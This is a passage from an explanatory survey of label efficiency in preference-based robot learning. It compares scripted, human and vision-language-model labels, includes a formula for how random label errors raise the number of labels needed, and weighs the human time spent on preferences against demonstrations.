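Later methods use both ideas in other forms. P-IQL applies a learned reward to every recorded step, and a policy pretrained on demonstrations already produces behaviour worth comparing. SURF (2022) goes further by using the reward model's confident predictions as labels for new pairs. CPL's experiments with human labels similarly expanded 100 or 500 answers into a much larger dataset. These added labels can extend the annotator's stated preferences to more examples, but they also spread any mistakes the model has learned.

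Labels from other tasks can also help. In *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL* (2022), Hejna and Sadigh first trained a reward model on earlier tasks and then adapted it to a new one. They reported a 20-fold reduction in the feedback needed for simulated manipulation. The reduction depends on what the tasks have in common. A model trained to recognise progress towards grasping an object may be useful for many tasks, but it can't predict how gently a new user wants the robot to handle a cup.

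### Starting from a strong policy

A strong generative policy needs fewer labels because it can already move the robot well, so the labels only have to make some of its existing behaviours more common. In principle, one correct answer could identify which of two known behaviours a user wants. In practice, it takes more because the policy has to learn what distinguishes the two, and some answers may be wrong.

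The simulated hopper in Christiano and colleagues' experiment had to discover how to do a backflip as well as learn that people wanted one, so its 900 comparisons covered more than RoDiF's 20 attempts did. RoDiF's pretrained policy had the advantage of earlier demonstrations, and the count of preference labels leaves out the work of recording those demonstrations.

### Scripted labels and human labels

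Scripted labels can also require the numerical reward that preference training is supposed to make unnecessary. To label the MetaWorld segments, Shan and colleagues used regret estimates from a second agent, which had learned the task from that reward by reinforcement learning. This is acceptable in a benchmark, but someone with a new task usually has no such agent.

Two of the studies discussed earlier tested both scripted and human labels on the same tasks. In Christiano and colleagues' experiments, human labels were sometimes half as efficient as scripted ones, whereas AlignDiff did better with human labels overall.

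Random mistakes could explain a disadvantage for human labels. When two items are close in quality, a random error rate of e multiplies the number of labels needed for the same precision by

1 / (1 − 2e)²

An error rate of 10 per cent requires about 1.6 times as many labels. A rate of 15 per cent requires about twice as many, which is enough to explain the lowest efficiency that Christiano and colleagues found. A rate of 30 per cent requires 6.25 times as many.

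Human labels can be better than scripted ones when the script measures the wrong thing. For example, the speed and height that AlignDiff's scripts measured may not match how people perceive a movement. More scripted labels would not fix such a mismatch, because the script would repeat the same errors.

### Vision-language models as labellers

A vision-language model can compare images or videos using a written description of what the user wants. RL-VLM-F (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) uses such comparisons for reinforcement learning. It gives the model a written goal and two images of the robot's environment. The model describes the images and their differences, then chooses the one closer to the goal or states no preference. RL-VLM-F trains a reward model on these answers, and the robot learns from the resulting reward.

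Single images can't show how smooth a movement was, which is also a limitation of FDPP. *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback Without Reward Modeling* (Luu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) instead has a vision-language model compare trajectory segments and trains the policy directly on its preferences. Chen and colleagues suggest generating FDPP's labels from a text description too, but leave this to future work.

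The labels are cheap, but they may not match human judgement. Tian and colleagues tested general-purpose reward models, which do a similar job, and found that they agreed with people about 75 per cent of the time on picking and placing objects but only about 57 per cent on using tools. If the disagreements were random errors, the formula above would require about four times as many labels for picking and placing and about 50 times as many for using tools.

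Many of a labelling model's errors are probably systematic. If the model misses a lid a robot has knocked into a bowl, it may miss the same mistake in every video. Collecting more answers from the model would only reinforce the error, so engineers need to check some of its answers against human ones. With 100 randomly chosen pairs, they can measure an agreement rate near 75 per cent to within about nine percentage points. This is enough to tell whether the model is generally useful, but rare and dangerous mistakes require a separate check.

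Combining a model's output with a few human answers, as CLIFT does, takes far less human time than labelling everything by hand.

### What the same human time could buy

The fairest way to compare preferences with demonstrations or reward design would be to give each the same amount of human time. None of the experiments in the table does this for all three. *Uni-RLHF* (Yuan, Hao and colleagues, 2024) reports that policies trained on crowd-sourced feedback performed competitively with those trained on well-designed rewards, but that comparison does not account for the hours people spent.

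At three to five seconds per answer, FDPP's 1,024 comparisons would take roughly 51 to 85 minutes. In that time, the same person could record 51 to 85 demonstrations if each took a minute, including resetting the scene. That is fewer than the 100 to 200 that Chen and colleagues say a new diffusion policy typically needs, although it might be enough to adapt an existing one. Writing a rule would probably be faster than either method for the forbidden rectangle in Push-T, but people may not know how to write one for a quality such as moving like a human.

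FlowPRO offers a closer comparison between preferences and demonstrations, because Wu and colleagues used the same collection protocol for FlowPRO and DAgger. But ordinary DAgger doesn't require the operator to return the robot to an earlier position and rebuild the scene. If those steps take as long as the correction, a DAgger operator could collect twice as many corrections in the same time. FlowPRO's lead might therefore be smaller if both methods had equal operator hours.
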